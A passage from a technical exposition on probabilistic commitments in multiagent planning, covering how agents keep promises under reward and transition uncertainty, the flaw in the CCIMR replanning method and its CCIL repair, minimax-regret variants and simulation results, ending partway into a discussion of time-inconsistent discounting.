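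The promised probability is the one that held when the provider made the promise, even if later events change it. In Durfee and Singh's fuller version of the gate problem, a switch works only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the robot promises an open gate with probability 0.7, has time for one attempt, and the switch fails. No policy can now open the gate, but the robot kept its promise because it followed a policy that had a 70 per cent chance of success. A rule that required it to restore the original probability after every setback would be impossible to follow.

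Zhang and colleagues compare the provider to a surgeon, who can't promise that an operation will succeed and may discover a more urgent problem partway through. The patient can still trust the surgeon to act within professional standards. *A Question of Trust* (2006) had already proposed assessing promises by an agent's strategy.

The robot may therefore drop its goal because of news about its reward only if its policy already allowed for this and still met the promised probability. If it promised to open the gate with certainty, it must go to the switch and accept −5.01. If it promised a probability of 0.5 and expects a crowd half the time, it can plan from the start to open the gate only when there is no crowd. Such a promise has exceptions, like one with an escape clause, but the recipient knows how probable they are, even if she doesn't know what they are.

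Since news about rewards never prevents a provider from following its original policy, it can always keep a promise that was feasible when it made it, as long as only the reward is uncertain. The probability of success is an average over the possible reward functions:

$$\Pr\big(s_T\in\Phi\mid s_1,b,\pi\big)=\sum_i b_i\,\Pr\big(s_T\in\Phi\mid s_1,R_i,\pi\big)$$

If the policy ignores news about rewards, all the probabilities on the right are equal, so learning which $R_i$ is true does not change the probability that the gate is open. For the policy that opens the gate only when there is no crowd, the two probabilities are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

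### When the agent is unsure what its actions do

This guarantee weakens when the provider is learning about the effects of its actions. Suppose only one of two switches works, and each is equally likely to be the working one. The robot plans to use the left switch, so it promises that the gate will be open with probability 0.5. On the way, it learns that only the right switch works. It can still follow its original policy, but it now knows that doing so will leave the gate shut.

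Intuitively, the agent should go right. Durfee and Singh accept that a faithful agent might have to leave its original set of policies after such a discovery, but the promise would mean nothing if the agent could do so without limit. They also can't require it to meet the original probability from its current state, because that may be impossible. In 2015 they left open the problem of what the promise should require in such cases.

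Zhang and colleagues respond by averaging over the possible effects of actions as well as the possible rewards. The provider again only has to follow a suitable policy, so they describe meeting the commitment as "entirely under the agent's control". In the two-switch example, the robot may go to the right, because a policy of using whichever switch works would have had a probability of 1. But the policy of always going left had a probability of 0.5 at the outset, so a robot that walks to the broken switch has still technically met its commitment. A provider that sticks to its policy regardless of what it learns still gives the recipient the promised chance when only the rewards are uncertain, but when the effects of actions are uncertain too, the policy may turn out to have no chance of success.

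### A promise to open the gate half the time

In the gate example with one reliable switch, the robot can keep a promise of 0.5 by tossing a coin at the fork, or by opening the gate only if there is no crowd. Both satisfy the definition, but the robot's rewards are very different:

| | Robot's average reward | Person's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise certainty, always open the gate | −2 | 3 | 1 |
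| Promise 0.5, toss a coin | −1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Promise 0.5, open only if there is no crowd | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Promise nothing, always go to the refuge | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The 0.1 is the average of 1.01 and −0.81. A robot that uses only the mean reward would promise certainty. As before, it does worse than a robot that plans for what it may learn.

Which promise is better depends on how much the person values an open gate. If it is worth $g$ to her, the promise of certainty gives a combined total of $g-2$, and the promise of 0.5, kept by watching for the crowd, gives $0.1+g/2$. The second is larger whenever $g$ is below 4.2, the reward the robot loses by going through the crowd. Promising a probability between 0.5 and 1 never beats the better of these two. The robot would have to go through the crowd some of the time, and each time would reduce its reward by 4.2 and give her $g$, so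 the total is highest if it does this either always or never.

All of this assumes that a promise half as likely to be kept is worth half as much. Durfee and Singh instead define a promise's value as what the recipient can get by planning as well as possible around it. In their example, an operator who is promised an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95 can prepare to use it. If the promise is for one minute with probability 0.5, she starts doing the analysis herself as a backup, and so gets less from the promise.

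Waiting in vain might also leave the person at the gate worse off by $w$ than if she had taken the detour at once. Her average gain from relying on the promise of 0.5 is then $(3-w)/2$, and the total falls to $1.6-w/2$. If $w$ exceeds 1.2, the robot should promise certainty after all, although this means walking into the crowd half the time.

Another limitation of the example is that a promise of 0.5 and an honest forecast lead to the same behaviour. With no crowd, the robot gets 1.01 by opening the gate and −0.79 by going to the refuge, so a selfish robot that watched for the crowd would open the gate half the time without promising anything.

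### A test in a windy maze

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference in an L-shaped maze, where the provider moves along one arm and the recipient along the other. Wind from an open door at the corner stops the recipient's moves towards the corner nine times in ten. The recipient gets a reward of 3 for each step it spends at the corner and 0.1 for each step at its starting cell. The provider can permanently shut the door by walking four cells to the corner.

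The value of the walk to the provider depends on which of three equally likely reward functions is true. One gives nothing for being in the corridor, one gives a reward that grows towards the corner, and one gives a penalty that grows in the same way. The provider finds out which is true once it sets off. The problem lasts ten steps, and the provider gets 0.1 per step if it stays at home.

| | Provider | Recipient | Total |
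|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only (probability 1/3) | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Promise of 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| Promise of 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Promise of 0.8 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 16.11 |
| Full commitment (probability 1) | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

A fully committed provider always goes to the corner, while one that only forecasts its behaviour goes when the corridor is rewarding, which happens one time in three, and otherwise turns back. The promise of 0.7 produced the highest total of those tested. For the promise of 0.8, the article gives a total of 15.61, but the two rewards add up to 16.11.

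This follows from the reward functions. The provider gets only 0.4 less reward by going on to the corner than by turning back if the corridor is neutral, but 12.4 less if it is painful. A shut door is worth about 9.4 to the recipient. The provider should therefore go on when the corridor is neutral and turn back when it is painful, which means shutting the door two times in three. That promise would give a total of about 16.5, slightly better than a promise of 0.7. In this maze, unlike at the gate, the promise makes the provider do something it would rather not do, because a selfish provider would turn back even in the neutral corridor.

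The recipient's reward rises almost exactly in proportion to the probability, so here half the probability is worth about half the gain. One reason is that the recipient loses little by waiting. The test also assumes that the two agents choose the promise that gives the highest joint total. A selfish provider would offer one third, and under the definition it has no reason to offer more.

### Let down in good faith

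Suppose the robot promised 0.5, found the crowd and went to the refuge. The gate is shut, and the robot's good faith doesn't help the person who waited for it. She might complain that its designers have redefined promises so that leaving her stranded doesn't count as breaking one.

But there are good reasons to judge the robot by its conduct rather than only by results. Munindar Singh gives the example of a paramedic who treats an apparent heart failure with the recommended dose of the recommended drug. The paramedic has done the right thing even if the patient dies. Singh also describes an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. If 20 passengers fail to turn up, everyone else gets a seat and the airline escapes without penalty. But by the prescriptive standard, if each ticket promised a seat for certain, the airline broke its promise as soon as it adopted a policy that might leave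 someone behind.

A standard for the provider's conduct doesn't settle who should bear the loss when the gate stays shut. The person accepted the risk only if she knew the probability and could plan for it. Even then, the robot knows after one step that it won't open the gate, and the definition doesn't require it to tell her. If the robot told her, she might still have time for the detour. Jennings's convention that an agent must warn those who depend on it would fill this gap, and the parties could also add compensation. Both are compatible with the prescriptive definition.

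When a promise leaves room for the robot to change its mind, she also depends on how well the robot predicts its own future reward. Durfee and Singh (2016), in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, assume that the provider's model is accurate and set aside agents that promise what they can't do. An error about rewards doesn't harm her if the robot's policy ignores rewards. But if the robot opens the gate only when there is no crowd, she relies on its estimate of how often crowds gather. If it sincerely promised a one-in-two chance of opening the gate, but there is a crowd nine times in ten, the gate will open only one time in ten.

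She also can't easily check whether the robot acted in good faith. Munindar Singh warns against writing an agent's private policies into its commitments, partly because outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had followed them. If a merchant promises to send the oldest cello string in stock, the customer can't know which one arrived. The prescriptive definition reduces this problem by fixing only a probability and leaving the choice of policy to the provider. But if she finds the gate shut, she still can't tell whether the cause was bad luck, a permitted change of mind or a broken promise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is an open question when others can see the results of an agent's decisions but not the decisions themselves.

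A record of how well an agent has met its past commitments would help, and *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* describes a way to measure this. If the promises are probabilistic, the record needs to be long. An honest provider that makes ten separate promises at 0.7 will deliver on five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so a run that poor is weak evidence of dishonesty. Over a hundred promises, an honest provider would almost never deliver on as few as fifty.

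### Promises to keep things as they are

A provider can also promise to leave something alone. *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives the example of an open door that the recipient wants kept open but the provider wants to close to clean behind it. For the provider, keeping this promise is nearly the same problem as keeping a promise of achievement, since the door must be open at time $T$ with at least the promised probability. Earlier researchers had nevertheless found it harder to coordinate around promises of maintenance. Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the recipient, who knows the probability that the door will be open at time $T$ but not what may happen before then. The earlier researchers had assumed that the provider's task was the harder part.

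If the gate starts shut, not knowing when it will open does limited harm. The person can plan as if it will open at the last permitted moment. If it opens earlier, she can keep her plan or switch to a better one. Compared with knowing the true timing, she loses at most the difference between what she could get with the gate always open and with it always shut. The proof assumes that the gate changes at most once, that she never prefers it shut, and that the provider does no more than it promised.

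If the gate starts open, planning for it to shut immediately doesn't give the recipient the same protection. *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) gives an example with ten cells in a row, numbered 0 to 9, and a gate between cells 0 and 1. The recipient starts in cell 3 and loses 1 per step until she reaches either end, for up to ten steps. With the gate always open she would get −3, and with it always shut she would walk the other way and get −6. The provider promises only a tiny chance that the gate will still be open at step 4.

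She expects the gate to shut at once, so she steps away from it, but it stays open. Her plan allowed for the gate to shut either immediately or just after the deadline, so she concludes that she has time to get through and turns back. The gate shuts at step 4, just as she reaches it, and the ten steps run out before she can get to the other end. Her total is −10, which is 7 worse than if she had known the timing, and worse than if she had ignored the gate. The gate does the most harm if it shuts just before she uses it, when she has already made the journey.

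Even with a promise of 0.3, which is less extreme than one with almost no chance of success, the recipient could lose 14.9 under a rule that plans for the least favourable closing time. The limit that holds for achievement would have been 12. Zhang and colleagues tried five rules for guessing when the gate might shut, and none kept the loss within that limit in every case. They believe no rule can, but haven't proved it.

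They also compared the rules on randomly generated problems, with 2,500 pairs of providers and recipients in each setting, and measured losses as a percentage of the same limit. For achievement, planning for the last permitted moment lost at most 0.4 per cent on average in any setting. The corresponding rule for maintenance lost from 0.01 to 22.66 per cent.

The provider can reduce the recipient's losses by also promising probabilities for earlier times. In the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the recipient the probabilities at the first step and halfway to the deadline. This greatly reduced losses for maintenance promises and made less difference for achievement promises. But each extra probability that the provider must honour rules out some of the policies it could adopt after learning more about its reward. A robot that promises to keep a gate open may therefore have to give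 up more freedom to change its mind than one that promises to open it.

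## Algorithms that revise a plan and still keep its commitments

A provider that has made a probabilistic commitment must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the commitment. If it replans after learning about its reward, the new plan must keep the commitment too. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues published a replanning method with a proof that a provider using it would always keep its commitments, but in 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that the method sometimes led the provider to break them, and replaced it.

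### A promise as one more constraint

A policy's value depends on the expected visit counts from the mean-reward proof, which planners call the policy's occupancy measure. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The same cell at two steps counts as two states, so the robot can visit each state at most once. This makes $x(s,a)$ the probability that the robot reaches $s$ and takes action $a$ there.

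A planner can choose the counts first and work out the policy afterwards. The counts must be consistent, which means that the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a')=\delta(s')+\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0$$

Here $P$ gives the chance of each next state, and $\delta(s')$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. A promise to be in one of the states $\Phi$ at time $T$ with probability $\rho$ adds one more line. If $\Phi_T$ contains the states in $\Phi$ that belong to time $T$, then

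$$\sum_{s\in\Phi_T}\sum_a x(s,a)\ \ge\ \rho$$

The planner looks for the counts that satisfy these conditions and maximize $\sum x(s,a)R(s,a)$. It then sets the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ to $x(s,a)$ divided by the total count for $s$.

Every expression here is a weighted sum of the unknown counts, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Working directly with the action probabilities would make the problem nonlinear, because the chance of reaching the switch is a product of the probabilities at each step on the way there.

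For the gate with one reliable switch, the program has a single variable, the probability $x$ that the robot goes from the fork to the switch. Under the mean reward, the robot expects −2 if it opens the gate and −0.8 if it goes to the refuge, so its expected total is $-0.8-1.2x$. This total is highest when $x$ is as small as possible, but the promise requires $x\ge\rho$. For a promise of 0.5, the robot does best by going to the switch with probability 0.5, for an expected total of −1.4.

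An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but the coin toss shows that the best policy can require randomness when there is a promise to keep. A robot that had to decide in advance what to do at the fork, and planned with the mean reward, could keep a promise of 0.5 only by always opening the gate, for a total of −2. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2016 that forbidding randomness never helps the provider and sometimes reduces its reward. Without randomness, the provider can achieve only certain probabilities of success, so it often has to deliver more than it promised.

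### Planning for all the news or none of it

To make the best use of what it may learn, the robot can solve the same linear program with belief states in place of physical states. Zhang and colleagues called this the Extended Belief State algorithm. At the fork, the robot now has two numbers to choose. Let $u$ be the probability that there is no crowd and it opens the gate, and $v$ the probability that there is a crowd and it opens the gate. Neither can exceed 0.5. Opening the gate gains it 1.8 without a crowd and loses it 4.2 with one, so its total is

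$$-0.8+1.8u-4.2v,\qquad u+v\ge\rho$$

To keep a promise of 0.5, the agent sets $u=0.5$ and $v=0$, and its expected total is 0.1. To keep a promise of 0.7, it must also raise $v$ to 0.2. It then goes to the switch two times in five when it finds a crowd, and its expected total falls to −0.74.

This plan is the best possible, but computing it is practical only for small problems because larger ones have too many belief states. Zhang and colleagues estimated that six steps in a simulated rover problem with three rocks on a three-by-three map would produce about 100 million belief states.

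The alternative that takes the least computation is to solve the program once with the mean reward and follow the result to the end. This Mean Reward algorithm needs only the physical states. It always keeps the promise but can't use new information about rewards. At the gate, it gets −1.4, compared with 0.1 for full planning.

### Replanning as the news arrives

The iterative mean-reward approach lies between these two extremes and replans with the new mean after each observation. If the robot has made a promise, it also has to decide what the promise requires of each new plan. It can't always require the new plan to reach the promised state with the original probability from its current state, because that may be impossible, as with the switch that failed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in state A promises to be in D after two steps with probability 0.8. Its first step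 takes it either to B, from which it can reach D for certain, or to C, from which no plan reaches D with probability 0.8.

The rule can also be too weak. Suppose the agent has a 0.8 chance of landing in B and cannot reach D from C. It can keep its promise of a 0.8 chance of reaching D only by always going on to D from B. If it replanned in B and aimed for a 0.8 chance from there, its overall chance of reaching D would be only 0.64.

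The 2016 method, Commitment-Constrained Iterative Mean Reward (CCIMR), instead calculates every new plan's chance of success from the first step. The robot solves the linear program again as if from the first step, using the new mean reward but keeping the counts for all past steps fixed at their values in the previous plan. The new plan must still have the promised chance of success. The robot takes the next action in this plan and repeats the process. At least one acceptable plan always exists, because the previous one qualifies.

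The robot at the gate has promised to open it with probability 0.5, so it starts with the coin-toss plan. If it finds no crowd, it switches to opening the gate for certain. If it finds a crowd, it prefers the refuge, but its plan must still have a 0.5 chance of opening the gate, so it tosses the coin. Overall, it opens the gate three times in four and expects −0.95, which is better than −1.4 but well short of 0.1. It opens the gate more often than it promised because it doesn't count the certain opening when there is no crowd towards the 0.5 it owes.

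### How the 2016 method can break a promise

*On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* explains why CCIMR keeps the past part of a robot's policy fixed. Durfee and Singh warn that if a robot follows the first half of one promise-keeping policy and then the second half of another, it may not keep the promise. Fixing the past prevents this for any single sequence of events. But when chance can lead to several places, the robot can still combine parts of different policies across those places.

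In a footnote to the 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues reported "corner cases" in which a dishonest provider could use CCIMR to increase its own reward. The article doesn't include an example, so the following one is not theirs. A courier robot is equally likely to end up at X or Y. It can deliver a parcel from either place, though doing so reduces its own reward, and it has promised to deliver with probability 0.5. It first plans to deliver only if it ends up at X.

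The robot lands in X, learns how much reward it would lose by delivering there, and replans. It considers delivering only from Y. This plan matches everything the robot has done so far and has a 0.5 chance of delivery when judged from the start, so it passes the test. The robot also prefers it, because it is in X and would no longer have to deliver. If it had landed in Y, it would have kept its first plan, which doesn't require delivery there. In both cases the robot never delivers, even though every plan it follows passes the test.

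This case assumes that the robot chooses the best plan for the place it has reached, as the 2016 paper's rule states. The paper's linear program instead counts the rewards in every place the robot might have reached by that step, which makes the fault less likely but doesn't remove it. Suppose delivery carries a penalty of 10 with probability 0.9 and no penalty otherwise, independently at X and Y, and the robot learns the penalty only where it lands. If it lands in X and finds a penalty of 10, the expected penalty at Y is still 9, so the program moves the delivery to Y. Likewise, the program moves the delivery to X if the robot lands in Y and finds a penalty of 10. The robot therefore delivers only when it finds no penalty, which happens one time in ten.

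Zhang and colleagues don't say where the 2016 proof goes wrong, but the error appears to be in its last step. The proof correctly shows that each plan the robot may end up with has at least the promised chance of success if followed from the start. It then averages over those plans:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sum_\pi \Pr(\text{robot ends up with }\pi)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi\text{ from the start})$$

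The last factor should be the chance of success given that the robot has ended up with $\pi$. This can differ from $\pi$'s chance of success from the start, because the robot's choice of plan depends on the state it happens to reach. In the courier case, the plan of delivering only from Y has a 0.5 chance of success from the start, but the robot adopts it only in X, where its chance of success is zero.

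Unlike the dishonest providers mentioned in the footnote, a robot can break a promise without intending to cheat. The courier does so just by running the algorithm as published and choosing the plan with the highest reward.

### The repair

The repaired method, Commitment Constrained Iterative Lookahead (CCIL), requires the new plan to have at least the same chance of success from the present situation as the old plan had. If the robot is in state $s_t$ with belief $b_t$ and has been following $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the new plan must succeed with probability at least

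$$\rho_t=\Pr\big(s_T\in\Phi\mid s_t,\,b_t,\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Under the courier's first plan, delivery was certain from X and impossible from Y. So $\rho_t$ is 1 if the courier lands in X, where it must deliver, and 0 if it lands in Y, where it can take any action. Similarly, the agent that promised to reach D must go there from B but has no such obligation in C. Within that limit, it can use what it has learned about its reward in both states.

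The proof that this works takes one line. The old and new plans are identical up to time $t$, so each situation $h$ that may arise at that time has the same probability under both, and

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid h,\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \sum_h \Pr(h)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid h,\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ \rho$$

The new plan does at least as well in every situation, so it does at least as well on average. The old plan always meets the requirement, so the robot always has an acceptable plan to follow. It can apply the same rule each time it replans.

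This condition is sufficient for keeping the promise, but stricter than necessary. A robot that approaches the gate with the coin-toss plan opens it with probability 0.5, whether or not there is a crowd. If it finds a crowd, the repaired rule still makes it toss the coin, so it still expects only −0.95. To get 0.1, it would have to move its obligation from the case with a crowd to the case without one, which the rule forbids once the robot has seen the crowd.

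Durfee and Singh described a method in 2015 that does move the obligation. After the robot observes a reward, it adds to its model the other observations it could have made and plans for all of them together. When it finds the crowd, it works out the best plan for both cases, which is to open the gate only when there is no crowd. This keeps the promise of 0.5 because the robot would have reached the same plan if it had found no crowd, but the courier reaches a different plan in each place. Durfee and Singh had too few results to make claims for their method, and it can't help when the robot has already taken a step that rules out the better plan.

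Engineers meet the same problem when they limit a robot's expected damage. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and rocks would do damage of 10 to the wheels. The rover must keep its expected damage to 5 or less. Its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, so the expected damage in A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it indicates none. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal plan is to enter A whatever the sensor indicates. A rover that replanned after a reading of rocks would choose the other, safe tunnel, because 8 exceeds the limit. Ho and colleagues call the original plan's behaviour "stochastic self-destruction", and propose applying the limit again at every point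 the rover may reach. This makes replanning consistent and means that at least one optimal plan involves no randomness.

If a promise had to hold at every point in this way, it could be impossible to keep, as it was in C, and it would rule out opening the gate only when there is no crowd. Whether good outcomes in one situation may make up for bad outcomes in another depends on what the constraint is for. For example, a recipient who planned for a 0.5 chance gets what she planned for, but the rover's low expected damage on other days doesn't help its owner.

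### How far to look ahead

Under the repaired rule, the robot can't change its obligations after the news arrives, so its first plan should allow for at least some of that news. Full planning allows for all of it but soon becomes too large. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Commitment Constrained Lookahead (CCL), in which the designer chooses a number of steps $L$. For the first $L$ steps, the robot's planned actions can depend on every change in its belief. After that, they depend only on the physical state and the belief it held at step $L$. If $L$ is zero, the actions don't depend on anything the robot learns about its reward, and if $L$ covers the whole problem, CCL is the same as full planning. In the gate example, one step is enough to get 0.1. CCIL adds replanning to CCL, looking $L$ steps ahead again every few steps.

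If only the rewards are uncertain, looking further ahead never lowers the expected total reward, because a plan with a longer lookahead can match any plan with a shorter one. It may no longer have access to the robot's earlier belief, but it can produce the same pattern of actions by randomising, since that belief contains no further information about where the actions lead.

When the effects of actions are also uncertain, a longer lookahead can do worse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent has promised to reach a particular place with probability 0.5. It first passes through one of two equally likely rooms, both of which lead to a junction where it must choose "up" or "down" twice. The controls work normally with probability 0.8 and are reversed otherwise. If the agent makes the same choice twice, it ends up either in the promised place or in a place that gives a reward of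 1 if the controls are normal. If it makes two different choices, the result is disastrous.

With a lookahead of one step, the plan can depend on which room the agent passed through. The agent chooses "up" twice after one room and "down" twice after the other, which keeps the promise and earns 0.4 on average. With a lookahead of two steps, the plan can depend only on what the agent knows at the junction, where both rooms look the same. If it chose at random there, it would have no record of its first choice. It couldn't work out that choice from where it landed, because it doesn't know whether the controls are reversed, so it couldn't be sure of repeating it. Its only safe plan is to choose "down" every time, which earns nothing. Looking ahead to the end would solve the problem, because the agent would then learn from the result of its first choice whether the controls were reversed.

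Uncertainty about effects also makes the calculation harder. The planner needs a separate set of counts for each way the world may work, and all the sets must come from a single policy. Enforcing this requires equations that multiply unknowns together, so the problem is no longer linear. Zhang and colleagues avoid these equations by allowing no randomness after step $L$. They can then use standard solvers, but they may miss a better plan that randomises later.

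### Promises without probabilities

So far the provider has known how likely each possible reward function is. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, consider a provider that has only a list of possible worlds, without their probabilities. Its policy must have the promised chance of success in every world. The provider can no longer keep a promise of 0.5 by opening the gate only when there is no crowd, because the chance of success would be zero in the world with a crowd.

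The provider can't average over worlds, so it also needs another way to compare policies. For each world, it takes the most it could have expected to earn while keeping the promise, had it known it was in that world, and subtracts what the policy earns there. The difference is the policy's regret in that world. The provider chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The test problem, Twin-States, has two states, A and B. Moving between them takes one step and gives no reward. A familiar action gives a reward of 2 per step in A and 3 in B. An unfamiliar one gives 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B, and the agent finds out which by trying it. The agent starts in A and has committed to end there. The table shows each method's largest regret for problems of different lengths.

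| | 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the regret of the next step only | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Choose among the plans that are best for one world | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| No lookahead | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Look ahead one or two steps | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Look ahead three steps or more | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Look ahead one step and replan after each | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The agent can try the unfamiliar action in A, move to B and try it there in three steps. If the problem is long enough, it does this, settles on the best action it has found, and returns to A in time. Its regret is largest when the unfamiliar action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The two trials then earn 1 in total, when the agent could have earned 3 on each of those steps, so it loses 5 however many steps remain.

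Choosing at random can lower the agent's largest regret even when every action has a deterministic effect. With only two steps, the agent should stay in A. If it tries the unfamiliar action first, its largest regret is 1. If it never tries that action, it may get 2 on each step when it could have got 5, for a regret of 6. If it tries the action with probability 6/7, its expected regret is 6/7 in each of the two worlds that produce those regrets, and smaller in the third.

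The repaired replanning rule first appeared in this setting. After some steps, the agent calculates its old plan's chance of success in each world it hasn't ruled out, and the new plan must do at least as well in every one of them.

Looking further ahead can again make a plan worse when the effects of actions are uncertain. In an example from the full version of the 2017 paper, an agent passes through one of two rooms before making a final choice. It passes through the first room 90% of the time in one world and 10% of the time in the other, and the right choice depends on the world. With one-step lookahead, the agent can choose based on which room it passed through, and its maximum regret is 0.1. With two-step lookahead, its plan depends only on what it knows after leaving the room. Neither world has been ruled out by then, so the agent can't use the room as evidence, and its maximum regret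 rises to 0.5. An agent that kept probabilities for the two worlds would retain that evidence in its belief.

### What the simulations found

The 2016 experiments used a fuller version of the gate problem, with two switches. One works 70 per cent of the time but is in a place that may become dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance at each step that the penalty rises. The other works half the time and is always safe. Zhang and colleagues looked for the promise that gave the highest joint total. For all three methods, the best deadline was step four, which leaves time for a single attempt. The best probability to promise was 0.62 with full planning and 0.5 with either the Mean Reward algorithm or CCIMR.

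The figure of 0.62 probably reflects a plan in which the robot uses the better switch if the cost doesn't rise during the first two steps, which has probability 0.64, and the safe switch otherwise. The gate then opens with probability $0.64\times0.7+0.36\times0.5=0.628$, and 0.62 is the highest promise below this value because the researchers tested promises in steps of 0.02. The methods that need less computation can't plan around information that hasn't arrived, and the safe switch alone opens the gate with probability 0.5. The best promise therefore depends on both the task and how well the provider can plan.

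CCIMR's largest reported gains came from RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover examines rocks and collects samples. The rover was committed to leaving the region by a series of deadlines, with a probability that rose steadily to 1 from one deadline to the next, and it received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed. On the largest map, with eight rocks and 49 steps, the Mean Reward algorithm scored 28.00 and CCIMR scored 53.58. On a smaller map with 25 steps, Mean Reward scored 15.00 and CCIMR scored 44.83.

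CCIMR produced these higher scores before its designers found the fault, so the scores aren't reliable evidence of what a rover that keeps its promises can earn. The score of 28.00 is exactly what a rover would get by staying as long as its promises allowed and earning nothing from the rocks. CCIMR's extra reward may come from good samples, but some of it could come from staying too long. The rover gains by delaying its departure, and the fault would let it assign the departure to places it might have reached but hadn't. The 2016 results include rewards and running times but not how often the rover left on time, which might have exposed the problem.

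Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired method on a version of RockSample that gives no reward for staying. The rover gains 1 for sampling a good rock and loses 1 for a bad one, and its plan must guarantee that it leaves by the end. With four rocks on a four-by-four map and 15 steps, the rover has just enough time to examine three rocks, so the optimal value is close to 1.5.

| | Average reward | Time in seconds |
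|---|---|---|
| Look ahead 3 steps, plan once | 0.60 | 23 |
| Look ahead 4 steps, plan once | 0.90 | 113 |
| Look ahead 5 steps, plan once | out of memory | – |
| Look ahead 2 steps, replan every 2 | 1.31 | 132 |
| Look ahead 3 steps, replan every 3 | 1.34 | 634 |

Repeated planning with a short lookahead did much better than the longest single plan that fitted in memory, and took about the same time. But this test provides little evidence about the repair itself. A rover that has promised to leave with certainty must be certain to leave from every situation it can reach, so the faulty rule cannot shift any of that obligation elsewhere.

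Another test, Change Detection, allowed some failure. An agent watches for a hidden change and earns more reward the sooner it raises the alarm after the change occurs. It is committed to keeping the chance of a false alarm to 20 per cent. Over 50 steps, the longest single plan that Zhang and colleagues could compute looked ten steps ahead and earned 0.16 in 761 seconds. Looking six steps ahead and replanning every three earned 0.31 in 33 seconds, but replanning only every six steps earned 0.13. New evidence arrives at every step, so a plan soon goes out of date.

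In Food-or-Fire, the agent doesn't know whether a small maze is open and empty, or has walls with either food or fire between them. The three cases are equally likely. The agent promises to reach an exit by the end with at least a set probability. If that probability is 0.5, it can stay with the food and leave in the other two cases, which gives it a two-thirds chance of exiting. If it is 0.8, the agent must also leave the food 40 per cent of the time. Three steps are enough to find out which maze it is in, and looking ahead that far gave most of the benefit. With a promise of 0.8, looking further still helped, probably because the solver allowed randomness only within the lookahead. Average reward never fell as the lookahead grew, though the theory doesn't guarantee this when the effects of actions are uncertain.

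All these test problems are small. The four-by-four rover map has 4,097 states, and the program needs an unknown for every combination of state and action, so it can't handle a continuous world as it stands. The simulated agents also had a complete list of possible rewards and, in the tests with probabilities, the right probability for each. If an agent's list is incomplete, CCIL still preserves the chance of success it calculates, but this may not be the true chance. The experiments can't show how large such errors would be outside a simulation, or whether people would find the promises useful.

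### Finding a good promise without trying them all

An agent choosing a promise may have to solve one of these programs for every probability and deadline it considers. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) shows that it can skip most of them. For a fixed deadline, the graph of the provider's best reward against the promised probability consists of straight segments, never rises, and never gets less steep. The provider can toss a coin between its plans for two promises, so its best reward for the promise halfway between them is at least the average of its best rewards for the two.

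At the gate with one switch, the provider's graph is flat at 0.1 up to a promise of 0.5, then falls by 4.2 for each unit of probability. The recipient's reward rises with the probability, at a rate that stays the same or increases, because she can choose a plan that relies more on the promise. Between two neighbouring corners of the provider's graph, the joint total is therefore a straight line or a convex curve, so its highest point is always at one end. The agents need to compare only the corners, which at the gate are 0, 0.5 and 1.

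The provider can find the corners of the reward graph by repeatedly halving the range of probabilities. If its reward at the midpoint is the average of its rewards at the two ends, the graph is straight between them and the provider can stop searching that part. When neither agent fully knows the other's situation, the provider offers a short list of promises and states its expected reward for each. The recipient adds its own expected rewards and picks the promise with the highest total. Zhang (2020), in *Making and Keeping Probabilistic Commitments for Trustworthy Multiagent Coordination*, reports that exploiting this structure reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. The provider still has to solve a planning problem for each promise it tests, and with full planning over beliefs, even one of those problems may be too large to solve.

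## Planning for a change of preference one can foresee

The person choosing between 100 and 110 dollars can predict their own change of mind, unlike the robot at the gate, which doesn't yet know whether there is a crowd. This is because under time inconsistency, the plan that is best now will predictably not be best later. A complete contingent plan doesn't protect against this, since the agent knows it will later judge the plan by a different standard.

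### Which ways of discounting keep a plan stable

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Champagne on 26 September may count for more because that day is a birthday, and this weight stays the same as the date approaches. The champagne may also count for less because the day is far off, and this weight changes each day.

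Let $\lambda(n)$ be the weight of a reward that is $n$ periods away. Someone at time $\tau$ who compares a reward at time $t$ with one a period later relies on the ratio

$$\frac{\lambda(t+1-\tau)}{\lambda(t-\tau)}$$

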